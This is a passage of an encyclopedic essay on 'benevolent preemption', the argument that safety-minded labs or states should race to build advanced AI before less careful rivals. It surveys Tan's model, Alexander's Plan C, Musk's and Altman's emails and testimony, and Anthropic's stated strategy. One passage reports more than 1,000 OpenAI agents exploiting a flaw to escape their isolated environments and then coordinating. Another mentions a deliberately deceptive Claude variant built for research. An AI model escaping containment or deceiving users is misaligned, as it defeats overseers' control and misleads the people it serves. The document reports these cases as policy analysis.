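# Benevolent preemption: why actors race to build advanced AI so that less careful rivals do not build it first

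## What benevolent preemption is

Benevolent preemption means building advanced artificial intelligence sooner than one otherwise would because one believes that rivals would build it less safely. For example, a laboratory's leaders might think that such a system could kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. A competitor is a few months behind them, spends little on safety and releases whatever it finishes. If the leaders slow down to be careful, the competitor will probably finish first. So they hire more engineers, buy more chips and bring their own schedule forward, because they fear the system would be even more dangerous if the competitor built it.

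Governments can reason this way too, so "actor" in this debate means any company or state that can build frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time.

The term "benevolent preemption" is recent. David Tan (2025) uses it in *The Suicide Region*, a finance paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do all the cognitive work people do). The term describes an actor that wants to be first because it thinks its rivals' safety protocols are inferior. Tan also calls this the "Savior's Trap". In economics, a firm preempts a rival when it invests earlier than it would like because it fears the rival will move first. "Benevolent" describes what the actor believes about itself, whether or not the belief is true. Tan calls it a trap because he thinks actors who reason this way bring closer the disaster they hope to prevent.

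People reasoned this way years before Tan named it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay in favour of taking a slowdown seriously, addresses a version of the argument from the essayist Scott Alexander. He argued that if safety-minded people try to slow AI, they will mostly slow it in the United States, and people elsewhere will go fast and take over the lead.

### The premises

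Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 with an essay against "SURA", his label for the view that people who think the work is dangerous should Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness, whatever others do. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), where he summarized the opposing plan as "Powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". In full, the argument for that plan has five premises and a conclusion.

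1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. (A claim of fact about the technology.)
2. Someone will build it soon, whatever we do. (A claim about rivals.)
3. The likely builder is less safe than we are. (A claim about the actor itself and about rivals, since it compares them.)
4. Going faster improves our chance of being first. (Mostly a claim about rivals: it fails if they speed up by as much.)
5. Being first lets us shape the outcome. (Partly a fact about the technology, partly a claim about what the actor itself would do.)
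6. So we should go faster.

Most people who dispute other parts of the argument accept that advanced AI is dangerous. Tan notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An actor that thought the danger negligible might still race, but for some other reason.

The "whatever we do" part of the premise is easier to doubt. If rivals would slow down once the actor did, nobody would have to build advanced AI soon, and much of the case for hurrying would disappear. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed that a frontier company stop its capability research on its own and start again if the others do not follow. This would test the premise instead of assuming it.

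The safety gap is the chance of catastrophe if a rival builds advanced AI first, minus the chance if the actor does. In a hypothetical case, the chance is 30% if the rival builds it first and 20% if the actor does, so the gap is ten points. If hurrying raises the actor's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 26% to 24%. This two-point reduction is the gap multiplied by the increase in the actor's chance of winning. But if hurrying also leaves less time for safety work, and so adds three points to the risk whoever wins, the overall chance becomes 27%, higher than if the actor had not hurried.

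Going from "this would lower the risk" to "we should do it" also requires a moral judgment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, rejects the idea that it is fine to do a wrong because someone else would do it anyway. He allows that a person weighing costs and benefits might still go ahead, but insists that they not pretend the act is innocent.

### Why there is a race, and why safety loses time in it

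A race is a competition in which arriving first is worth much more than arriving second, so each actor has reason to hurry. EA Forum's *AI race*, a reference entry, traces this "winner-take-all" structure to feedback loops that magnify the first team's benefits. In AI, the obvious loop is that a very capable system could help its owner build the next one. Tan assumes the extreme case, in which whoever comes second gets roughly nothing. AI companies have not experienced this so far. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company only in 2021, and it now sells some of the best models available. It is uncertain whether coming second will still be this rewarding once AI systems do much of the research.

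Much of the worry about haste concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a mild early example from 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) exploited a software flaw to escape the environments meant to isolate them, and some then divided up roles and worked together, according to NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). To find such behaviour before release, a developer has to test the system, work out why it behaved as it did, and often train it again. This work takes weeks, during which the people and chips doing it are not making the next system more capable. Tan calls this extra computing and time an "alignment tax", and he assumes in his model that the chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more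 slowly.

Safety work takes time and resources from capabilities work, but some safety research also needs a capable model to work on, which gives a careful actor a reason to build one.

Unlike a failure in an ordinary commercial race, a catastrophe from advanced AI would harm every actor, including those who had waited, so waiting does not protect an actor from a rival's error. A drug company that holds back, by contrast, can let its rival make the expensive mistakes and learn from them. Tan also contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which the side that does not strike keeps the peace and survives. In his algebra, the size of the disaster does not affect the choice between leading and following, because both sides suffer it alike. But if an actor believes it is safer than its rival, a larger disaster gives it more reason to hurry. Tan calls the extra value that the actor sees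 in going first the "saviour premium".

### Other reasons to race

An actor may want to be first for reasons unrelated to a rival's carelessness, such as profit, the power that the first such system would bring, or fear of living under a rival that has that power. In *Against racing to AGI*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue against the view that major actors, especially powerful nations, serve their own interests by reaching AGI before their competitors. They object that supporters of this view underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. The objections about risks and alternatives also apply to benevolent preemption, but the one about private benefits does not, because a benevolent preemptor could race without expecting any benefit to itself.

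Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model in 2016 with a term that separates these motives. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a team scores 1 if it wins the race and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins, the first team scores 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others, from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. A purely benevolent preemptor would have an enmity of 0, so it would be content to lose to a careful rival and would race only against a careless one.

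In principle, one could test for benevolent preemption by asking whether the actor would stop hurrying if its rival became just as careful. Nobody can run this test on a real company, and ordinary conduct does not settle the question, since companies buy the same chips whatever their reason for racing. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports an exchange that shows the difficulty. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed moves that looked like plain competition, among them deals for $500 billion of computing and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei pointed out that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of these.

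The motives may also reinforce each other. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, holds that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it favour its business aggressively. On that reading, the belief can be sincere and still serve the company's commercial interests. Someone who thinks the world is safer with their company in front will count each new contract as a gain for safety, and will have little occasion to distinguish the safety motive from the commercial one.

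### Careless rivals and rivals with bad aims

Actors often claim in the same speech that their rivals are less careful and that their rivals want worse things, but only the difference in care is a safety gap in the sense above. A careless rival builds a system that escapes its control, and suffers along with everyone else. If a rival has bad aims, its system may harm other people even when it works exactly as intended.

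Carelessness and bad aims also call for different remedies. An actor can share its safety techniques with a careless rival, which has good reason to use them. Sharing them with a rival that has bad aims would make that rival's system serve those aims more reliably. A pause that both sides can verify addresses carelessness by giving each side more time, but it does much less about bad aims, which will be the same when the pause ends.

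The argument for the "entente" strategy, under which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, is largely about actors' aims. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, replies that if the United States and China race to AGI, only the machines will win. If he is right that both governments would lose control, their aims hardly matter, because neither could carry out its own.

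Tan defines benevolent preemption by rivals' inferior safety protocols, but one of his examples concerns rivals' aims instead. In it, Sam Altman of OpenAI presents AGI under democratic, American leadership as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Tan's examples are also all public statements by executives, which are good evidence that people use this reasoning but much weaker evidence that it determines how fast anyone builds AI. Real cases tend to mix concerns about rivals' safety with concerns about their aims. In the interview with NPR, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described slowing down as a collective action problem that a single company cannot solve, and he also wanted the United States to keep its lead over China.

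### Taking part, keeping up, getting ahead

"Go faster" can mean at least three things, and speakers slide between them.

Benevolent preemption may mean only that a careful actor should build frontier systems at all. In Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, Anthropic's position was that leading on safety required building advanced models. One of the company's experiments shows why someone might think so. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, was working on a version of its model Claude that would deliberately deceive users, to see which training methods could remove the deception. A group without a capable model of its own would find that experiment hard to run.

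A stronger claim is that a careful actor must keep up. It need not lead, but if it falls far behind, it may lose the customers, researchers and influence that made taking part worthwhile. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support tools for pacing the whole frontier together.

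The strongest claim is that a careful actor must get ahead. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said on 29 September 2026, "You can't do safety from second place", a remark that Shapira discusses with his guest in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* Alexander's "Plan C" is a more detailed version. The careful companies accelerate to build as long a lead, measured in time, as they can over the next developer. While still ahead, they slow capability work and use the time to make their system safer, then release it at the last moment before the less careful catch up. The leads under discussion are short. Oliver Habryka, who finds the plan wild, spoke of an expected lead of six to twelve months in an exchange that Zvi reproduces.

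Alexander treats benevolent preemption as a fallback. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he ranks it as Plan C, after a mutual pause that includes governments and then a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Vitalik still says that Plan C is functionally the same as openly trying to win and dominate for one's own side. He seems to be right about the period before advanced AI is built, since both plans call for the same acceleration. The plans differ after that, because the careful one depends on a promise to slow down when doing so will require the greatest sacrifice.

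Tan's model concerns getting ahead of rivals, since his game ends when one side deploys. Taking part in frontier development is much easier to justify, because it only has to help safety enough to outweigh however much it speeds up development overall. An argument can therefore justify taking part without justifying getting ahead.

The two sides now disagree on three factual questions: whether the actor is really safer than the rivals it hopes to beat, how those rivals respond when it speeds up and when it holds back, and whether it would keep any lead it gained and use it to improve safety.

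## Who has reasoned this way in public, 2015 to 2026

Sam Altman made one of the clearest statements of benevolent preemption in a private email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, which a lawsuit later made public. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a nonprofit and might attract many of the field's 50 or so best people with start-up pay. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. Both messages are in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection of court exhibits.

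Altman made most of the argument in a few lines. He thought advanced AI was inevitable, cared who built it first, and proposed a large project to be first. He had thought about stopping AI, which suggests he considered it dangerous, though he did not write that. He also did not explain why Google would do worse.

A month later, on 24 June, Altman told Musk that the project should aim to build "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, in an email that Internal Tech Emails also quotes. He called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest. Spreading the technology widely would do little about misalignment, because a system that pursues unintended aims is no safer when many people own it. Altman's early case against Google was at least as much about who would hold the power as about who would be more careful.

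### What the lawsuit added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its change from a nonprofit to a business, and at the trial in spring 2026 he and Altman explained under oath why they had started it. Musk gave a reason that Altman's email had left out. He testified that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had told him it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans so long as AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that he told the court OpenAI exists because of that insult. He had wanted an open-source nonprofit, the opposite of Google.

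If Musk is right, Page did not mind the catastrophe, which is worse than being careless. But Musk is the plaintiff, and he was describing a private conversation from at least ten years earlier. Other evidence gives the safety motive some support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that material submitted before the trial showed that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly and safely than the profit-driven companies of Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg.

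Altman gave the court a different reason. He testified that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). That principle is hard to reconcile with benevolent preemption, which relies on the good intentions of whoever goes first. Altman also testified that he almost did not start OpenAI because he thought Google was so far ahead that it would be hopeless (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). He seems, then, to have accepted most of the argument for preemption in 2015 but doubted that a newcomer could be first, however much it hurried.

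People who distrusted Google could have founded a new laboratory without hurrying. Most of the evidence that they hurried, or wanted to, concerns Musk. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". In December 2018 he wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Internal Tech Emails lists both statements. Fortune (2024) described emails, released by OpenAI, in which Musk insisted that OpenAI raise billions of dollars to be relevant beside Google.

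Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI in 2018, testified that Musk explained at a staff meeting that year why he was leaving the board. By Achiam's account, as reported by ABC7 News, Musk told the 50 or 60 people present that Tesla would be competing with OpenAI for engineers, and that he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress in overtaking DeepMind and wanted to go his own way to move faster. An OpenAI employee told the court that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). OpenAI, which won the jury's verdict, had an obvious interest in this testimony, but the testimony is consistent with Musk's own emails, in which he worries about DeepMind's lead and asks for the money to close it.

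Altman came to see money in much the same way. By October 2020 he was writing that OpenAI could not match DeepMind without many billions of dollars. At the trial, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he argued that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise what OpenAI needed. He and Musk had set out to make OpenAI a safer alternative to profit-driven companies, but within a few years it was raising money as those companies do.

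The founders had also begun to distrust one another. In September 2017 they were negotiating over a new company, and Musk wanted control of it. Two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and said it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they answered that he might keep absolute control as the company made progress, whatever he intended at the time. Musk replied the same day that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

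Sutskever and Brockman objected that Musk's good intentions would not protect the others if he changed his mind. They did not accuse him of being careless about safety.

### Anthropic's first rationale

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Dubach, a blogger who went through a dozen of Amodei's interviews and many of his essays, summarizes half of the founding thesis as the belief that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded laboratories are at the frontier, so they have to be there.

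Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is narrower than that summary. The company's case there was that safety research needs frontier models, and it gave four reasons:

- The most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods and models change as the models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that only large models could supply it.

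In a footnote the company added that using another developer's model from outside is not enough for some of this research.

These are reasons to build frontier systems and not to fall far behind, but none of them requires beating anyone. Anthropic wrote that it had to make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies, but also that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and offered it to the public once the gap to the best public systems had narrowed. The company also said that if safety proved close to impossible, it would warn others and might try to halt progress.

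Anthropic was explicit about the danger in this account. It also expected rapid progress to continue, though it allowed that it might be wrong. It only implied a comparison with rivals. It wrote of the most safety-conscious research efforts and plainly counted itself among them, but it did not name any developer as less careful. About other actors, it warned only that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems.

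In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that the company did not discuss its own incentives, which he expects to push strongly towards acceleration, or how its actions would affect other laboratories. The second omission is a serious problem for anyone using the essay to argue for benevolent preemption, because that argument depends on how rivals respond.

### xAI

When Musk founded xAI in 2023, the laboratory he distrusted was OpenAI, which he had helped start. Fortune (2023) reported that he had hoped OpenAI would counter Google's dominance in AI and that he complained about what it had become. xAI was already spending money by mid-May. In an email about Twitter's unpaid bills on 15 May 2023, Musk wrote that buying GPUs, the chips that train AI models, was necessary and that xAI would pay for them.

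Three years later Musk told the court that nobody who hopes to profit from AI should control it, and that nothing else would stop it from "killing us all", as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported. He later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. By his own argument, xAI should not be building AI either. He did not have to explain this because SpaceX, which had recently acquired xAI, was in the legally restricted "quiet period" before a planned share sale.

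Each founder in this chain had a reason to distrust an earlier laboratory. Musk and Altman distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk then decided that OpenAI had failed too. None of the earlier laboratories shut down when a more safety-minded rival appeared.

### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic had only implied the comparison with rivals in 2023, but *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), its document on how its model should think and behave, makes it explicit. The company calls its position peculiar because it is developing a technology it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. It describes this as a calculated bet, reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

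Here Anthropic refers the reader to its 2023 essay, but the emphasis has shifted. In 2023 the company needed frontier models so that it could study them, a reason that would hold even if every rival were equally careful. In 2026 it also wants to hold a position that rivals would otherwise take, which makes sense only if those rivals are less safe. It still does not claim that it must be first or should go faster than it otherwise would.

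Later in the document, Anthropic restates its bet that it is better to take part in AI development and try to shape it than to abstain. It concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It also calls commercial success central to its mission, because revenue pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

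In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic considered what would happen if one laboratory slowed down. They wrote in the company's *When AI builds itself* that slowing the technology would probably be good if it were possible, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious actors catch up. They thought a unilateral pause could begin at once but would accomplish much less than a joint one. It would change which laboratory was ahead without creating the wider deliberation they thought was missing.

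Favaro and Clark also described the conditions under which Anthropic would expect to stop. Other developers at or near the frontier would have to slow or pause too, and do so verifiably. Several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions. They acknowledged that this would be difficult. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

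This is an argument against stopping unilaterally. It would justify going faster only if extra speed would put Anthropic ahead and keep it there, which Favaro and Clark did not claim. They did report that the company was speeding up. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though they said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

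### Tan's three examples

The closest thing to a list of cases in the academic literature is a footnote on benevolent preemption in the revised version of Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). Tan claims that Amodei, Musk and Altman have all put forward the reasoning explicitly, and that all three justify acceleration by the belief that they are more competent at safety than their rivals. The footnote quotes phrases from each man but gives no source or date for any of them.

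Tan writes that Amodei has argued Anthropic must race to the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. The phrase does not come from the 2023 essay. Tan himself infers that Anthropic therefore has to outpace its rivals, but a company in a close second place could also have considerable influence over standards. As Tan says, the published texts contain an argument for taking part in frontier development, and the 2026 constitution includes the comparison with less careful developers. The texts are poor evidence of an argument for accelerating that development, and the 2023 essay contains promises to the contrary. Sarah Heck's remark about second place is much closer to what Tan describes, but she made it in September 2026, after he had written. By then Amodei himself was asking the industry to slow down, in "We Must Pace the Frontier".

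According to Tan, Musk launched xAI to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" as a correction to misaligned competitors. Musk's complaints about OpenAI and his testimony about Google fit this account well, and they show that he entered the race because he distrusted the people already in it. His years at OpenAI would have given Tan better evidence of acceleration, since Musk wanted billions of dollars to compete with Google and reportedly left to move faster.

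Altman is the weakest of Tan's three examples, as Tan presents him. The phrases in the footnote are about deploying AI iteratively so that society can get used to it, a view about releasing systems that an actor could hold in any position in the race. The other half of the attribution, on AGI under democratic American leadership, is about who should have power. But Altman's email of May 2015, which Tan does not cite, is probably the best example of all.

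Among company leaders, Altman and Musk came closest to calling for more speed, and both were writing about Google. In its publications from 2023 to June 2026, Anthropic argued for being at the frontier and against leaving it unilaterally.

### Governments

When people apply this reasoning to states, they mostly worry that a rival will be powerful, rather than careless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "The free world must prevail" in June 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites it to show that some writers think whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. Tan cites Aschenbrenner for treating rigorous safety testing as something that would slow the United States too much in its contest with China. But Aschenbrenner also wanted a comfortable American lead for the sake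 of safety, because a country well ahead could use part of its lead to keep the technology under control. His case therefore rests on both safety and dominance, although he chiefly feared that China's authoritarian government would have a system that worked.

Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Altman had made the same comparison nine years earlier, but he wanted the technology to belong to the world. In the sentence that Rendall and colleagues quote, the Commission does not warn of catastrophe or claim that China would build AGI less safely.

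Donald Trump put the case for dominance more bluntly in September 2026, soon after Amodei's call to slow down. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote, and he insisted that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay ahead. He did not mention safety in either remark. A month earlier Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. He too was talking about which country would be ahead, although slowing a careless rival could also serve safety.

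Official Chinese texts do not seem to contain the matching argument, that China must build advanced AI before less careful Americans do. In 2017 China's State Council issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That ambition to lead an industry does not depend on a belief that Americans would build dangerous systems. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government asked developers to make sure that AI always stays under human control. Neither text commits China to reaching AGI first. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into doing so. Official texts are weak evidence about secret programmes in any country, but the claim that America must race because China is racing needs better support than the Chinese government's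 published aims.

The table sets six of the statements against the premises of the argument. "Absent" means absent from the words discussed here.

| Statement | AI may be catastrophic | It is coming anyway | Rivals are less safe | Being first matters | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email, May 2015 | Implied | Stated | Implied of Google, without a reason | Stated | Start a large rival project |
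| Anthropic's "Core views", March 2023 | Stated | Expected, with doubts | Implied | Absent | Do safety research on frontier models |
| The Commission's recommendation, 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Assumed | Race to AGI |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Stated | Assumed, with an "if" | Stated | Absent | Be at the frontier |
| Favaro and Clark, June 2026 | Stated | Others could carry on | Stated of the "least cautious" | Partly: others could inherit the lead | Pause only if others verifiably do |
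| Trump, September 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated | Stay ahead |

The table has no column for the premise that going faster improves one's chance of being first, because nobody in it defends it. Altman, the Commission and Trump assume it. Favaro and Clark consider how rivals would respond if Anthropic slowed down, but not if it sped up.

### Words as evidence of motive

Altman's 2015 email to Musk is better evidence of his reasoning than a speech would be, because he wrote it privately, before he had a company to defend. But Musk was rich and Altman wanted his help, so if Altman already knew that Musk was afraid of what Google might do, he had a strong reason to mention Google.

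In the letter in which they warned Musk about dictatorship, Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They had thought their shares in the company were good enough, so they had not pushed on the question of who would control AGI. The admission is more convincing because it is embarrassing, since they believed they might be in the highest-stakes conversation the world had seen and, by their own account, still let money affect what they did.

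Public statements about safety can also serve commercial ends, as critics pointed out in June 2026. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published Favaro and Clark's essay while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the essay was a genuine call to slow down, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a "bait and switch", according to Tom's Hardware. The timing gives grounds for suspicion but does not show that Favaro and Clark were insincere. Fortune overstated the essay's position by describing it as a call for an industry-wide pause. Favaro and Clark wanted the option of a pause, and said what they expected Anthropic to do if others paused.

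Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else had access to it. He complained that Anthropic did the opposite. Other laboratories could use the model to overtake its maker, so Howard was too quick to conclude that the frontier would stand still under his proposal. A benevolent preemptor would reject the proposal to avoid being overtaken, so Anthropic's refusal to act on it fits a safety motive as well as a commercial one.

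Public statements can show that someone knew the argument by a certain date and thought it acceptable to give as a reason. They can also contain promises that others can check later. Anthropic has said it expects it would pause alongside others, but this requires little of it for now because nobody has built the verification system it asks for. The statement would become real evidence if that system existed and the company had to choose whether to pause.

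It is much harder to tell from what people say how much the argument affects the pace of anyone's work. Sutskever and Brockman had worked with Altman for nearly two years when they told him, in the same letter, that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve. His stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

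## The case for the safer actor building first

Altman's or Musk's sincerity does not affect whether the argument is sound. A founder who mainly wanted money or power could still be right that the world would be safer with his company in the lead.

The case begins with the claim that the danger of advanced AI depends heavily on who builds it and how. Dario Amodei made this claim on 30 November 2026 in his second essay on pacing the frontier. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that the size of the risks was "something we could change with our actions". Amodei added that, with many actors able to build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously.

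If he is wrong about this, there is no safety gap. Alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend, might be so hard that even a careful company would fail, or so easy that even a careless one would succeed. Care makes a large difference only between these extremes. Elsewhere Zvi makes much the same point about Anthropic. He thinks the company looks great to anyone who believes its methods can solve the problems, difficult as they are, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond those methods.

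People who make the case claim four benefits for being at the front, though some of these do not require being first.

### Controlling the first dangerous system

The most ambitious claim is that whoever builds the first very capable system will have unusual power over what happens next. Such a system could do much of the research needed to build a better one, which could do still more, a process known as an intelligence explosion. A lead of a few months might grow, because the system would speed up all the work that followed. The system's owner would decide how thoroughly to test it, what to use it for and whether to release it, though a careless owner might have no control over it at all. An owner who did control it could use it to find weaknesses in other systems, strengthen defences against attack and improve alignment.

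In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous writer CA23 argues that Anthropic is in practice pursuing this benefit. CA23 infers from the company's conduct that it is racing as fast as it can to the most capable AI it thinks it can control. In CA23's account, the company will then pause, use up its lead on alignment research, finish the intelligence explosion, and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step that would end the danger for good, such as using the system to prevent anyone from building an uncontrolled one. Anthropic's own publications up to mid-2026 did not go nearly that far.

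CA23 describes this strategy as deeply flawed but lists several arguments in its favour. The first is that lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and this is one of the very few plans for it that anyone has laid out in full. CA23 also describes Anthropic's current models as obviously less misaligned in ordinary ways than OpenAI's. Finally, it argues that people today are not very moral, which might be a reason for Anthropic to want power. This argument is about who should hold power, so it is not part of benevolent preemption.

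To get this benefit a company has to be first, or close enough behind to take over before the first system has done much.

### A lead to spend on safety

When two companies are level, whichever one pauses to check its system falls behind. A company six months ahead can pause for nearly six months to test and repair its system and still finish first.

To use this time well, the company has to judge how close its systems are to being dangerous and how far behind its rival is, and it may not know either. If it stops too early, it will spend its months studying systems too weak to show the most serious problems, but if it waits too long, it will already have built a dangerous system. A cautious company would assume the danger is closer and its lead shorter than its best guess, and would therefore stop sooner and for less time.

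Anthropic provided a small example in late 2026, when it postponed pretraining for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company had decided to require better alignment and safety before training the next generation. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. The company also moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January.

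A company struggling to catch up would have found all this harder to do. The delay was only partial, because smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time. Plans that rely on using up a lead usually assume a lead of several months, but CA23 predicts that Anthropic's will be less than one month when it matters.

### Safety research on the most capable models

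Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need very capable models to study. Since then, models have also begun to do some research. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which Zvi reproduces, includes the company's statement that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.

Calvin counted this as evidence of acceleration. But a model that can lead work on AI development can probably do a good deal of safety research too, and the company with the best model would have the best assistant for it. The benefit to safety depends on how the company divides the model's time between safety research and capability work, which the model also speeds up.

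A close second would get most of this benefit, since it could study systems almost as capable as the leader's. It could also publish what it found, and then even a careless rival might build a safer system.

### Influence over rivals and governments

Amodei calls his strategy for influencing other companies a "race to the top". As Zvi explains it, this means showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using something like market pressure to make other companies adopt them, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

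Amodei gives hiring as an example. He says many candidates have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Zvi likes the method but suspects it could lead other companies to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Candidates know that Anthropic wants people who share its values, so they may name a safety practice whatever their real reason for joining.

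The evidence for this benefit is thin, since Amodei was describing his own company's success. But CA23, which is not meant to flatter Anthropic, also says the company has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

CA23 also calls commercial success extremely useful for influencing policy. Anthropic's use of that influence is disputed, and the company seems to have pushed for both stronger and weaker rules within a few months. Calvin complained about a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. According to Zvi, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei mentioned the company's support for export controls and for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. In his essay of 30 November, he asked for a legal minimum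 that would include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed independent organizations, and he opposed any broad override of state law.

According to Zvi, Amodei admits that a company can pursue a race to the top while in second place or tied for first. If so, influence and safety research are reasons to stay near the front, and only the other two benefits are reasons for a careful company to take the lead.

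Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, has argued that faster development could aid strategic stability, a condition in which rival states have little reason to attack each other first. This argument differs from benevolent preemption because it applies even if a state thinks its rival is equally careful, and because it concerns war between states rather than an AI system that its builder fails to control.

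### Plan A, Plan C and stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) sets out when safety-minded companies should try to use a lead. He starts with plans by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and combines them into two.

Under Plan A, people work for a global pause on AI development, which Alexander hopes would last for decades. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment or on making humans more intelligent, or people could strengthen the pause so that it could continue indefinitely.

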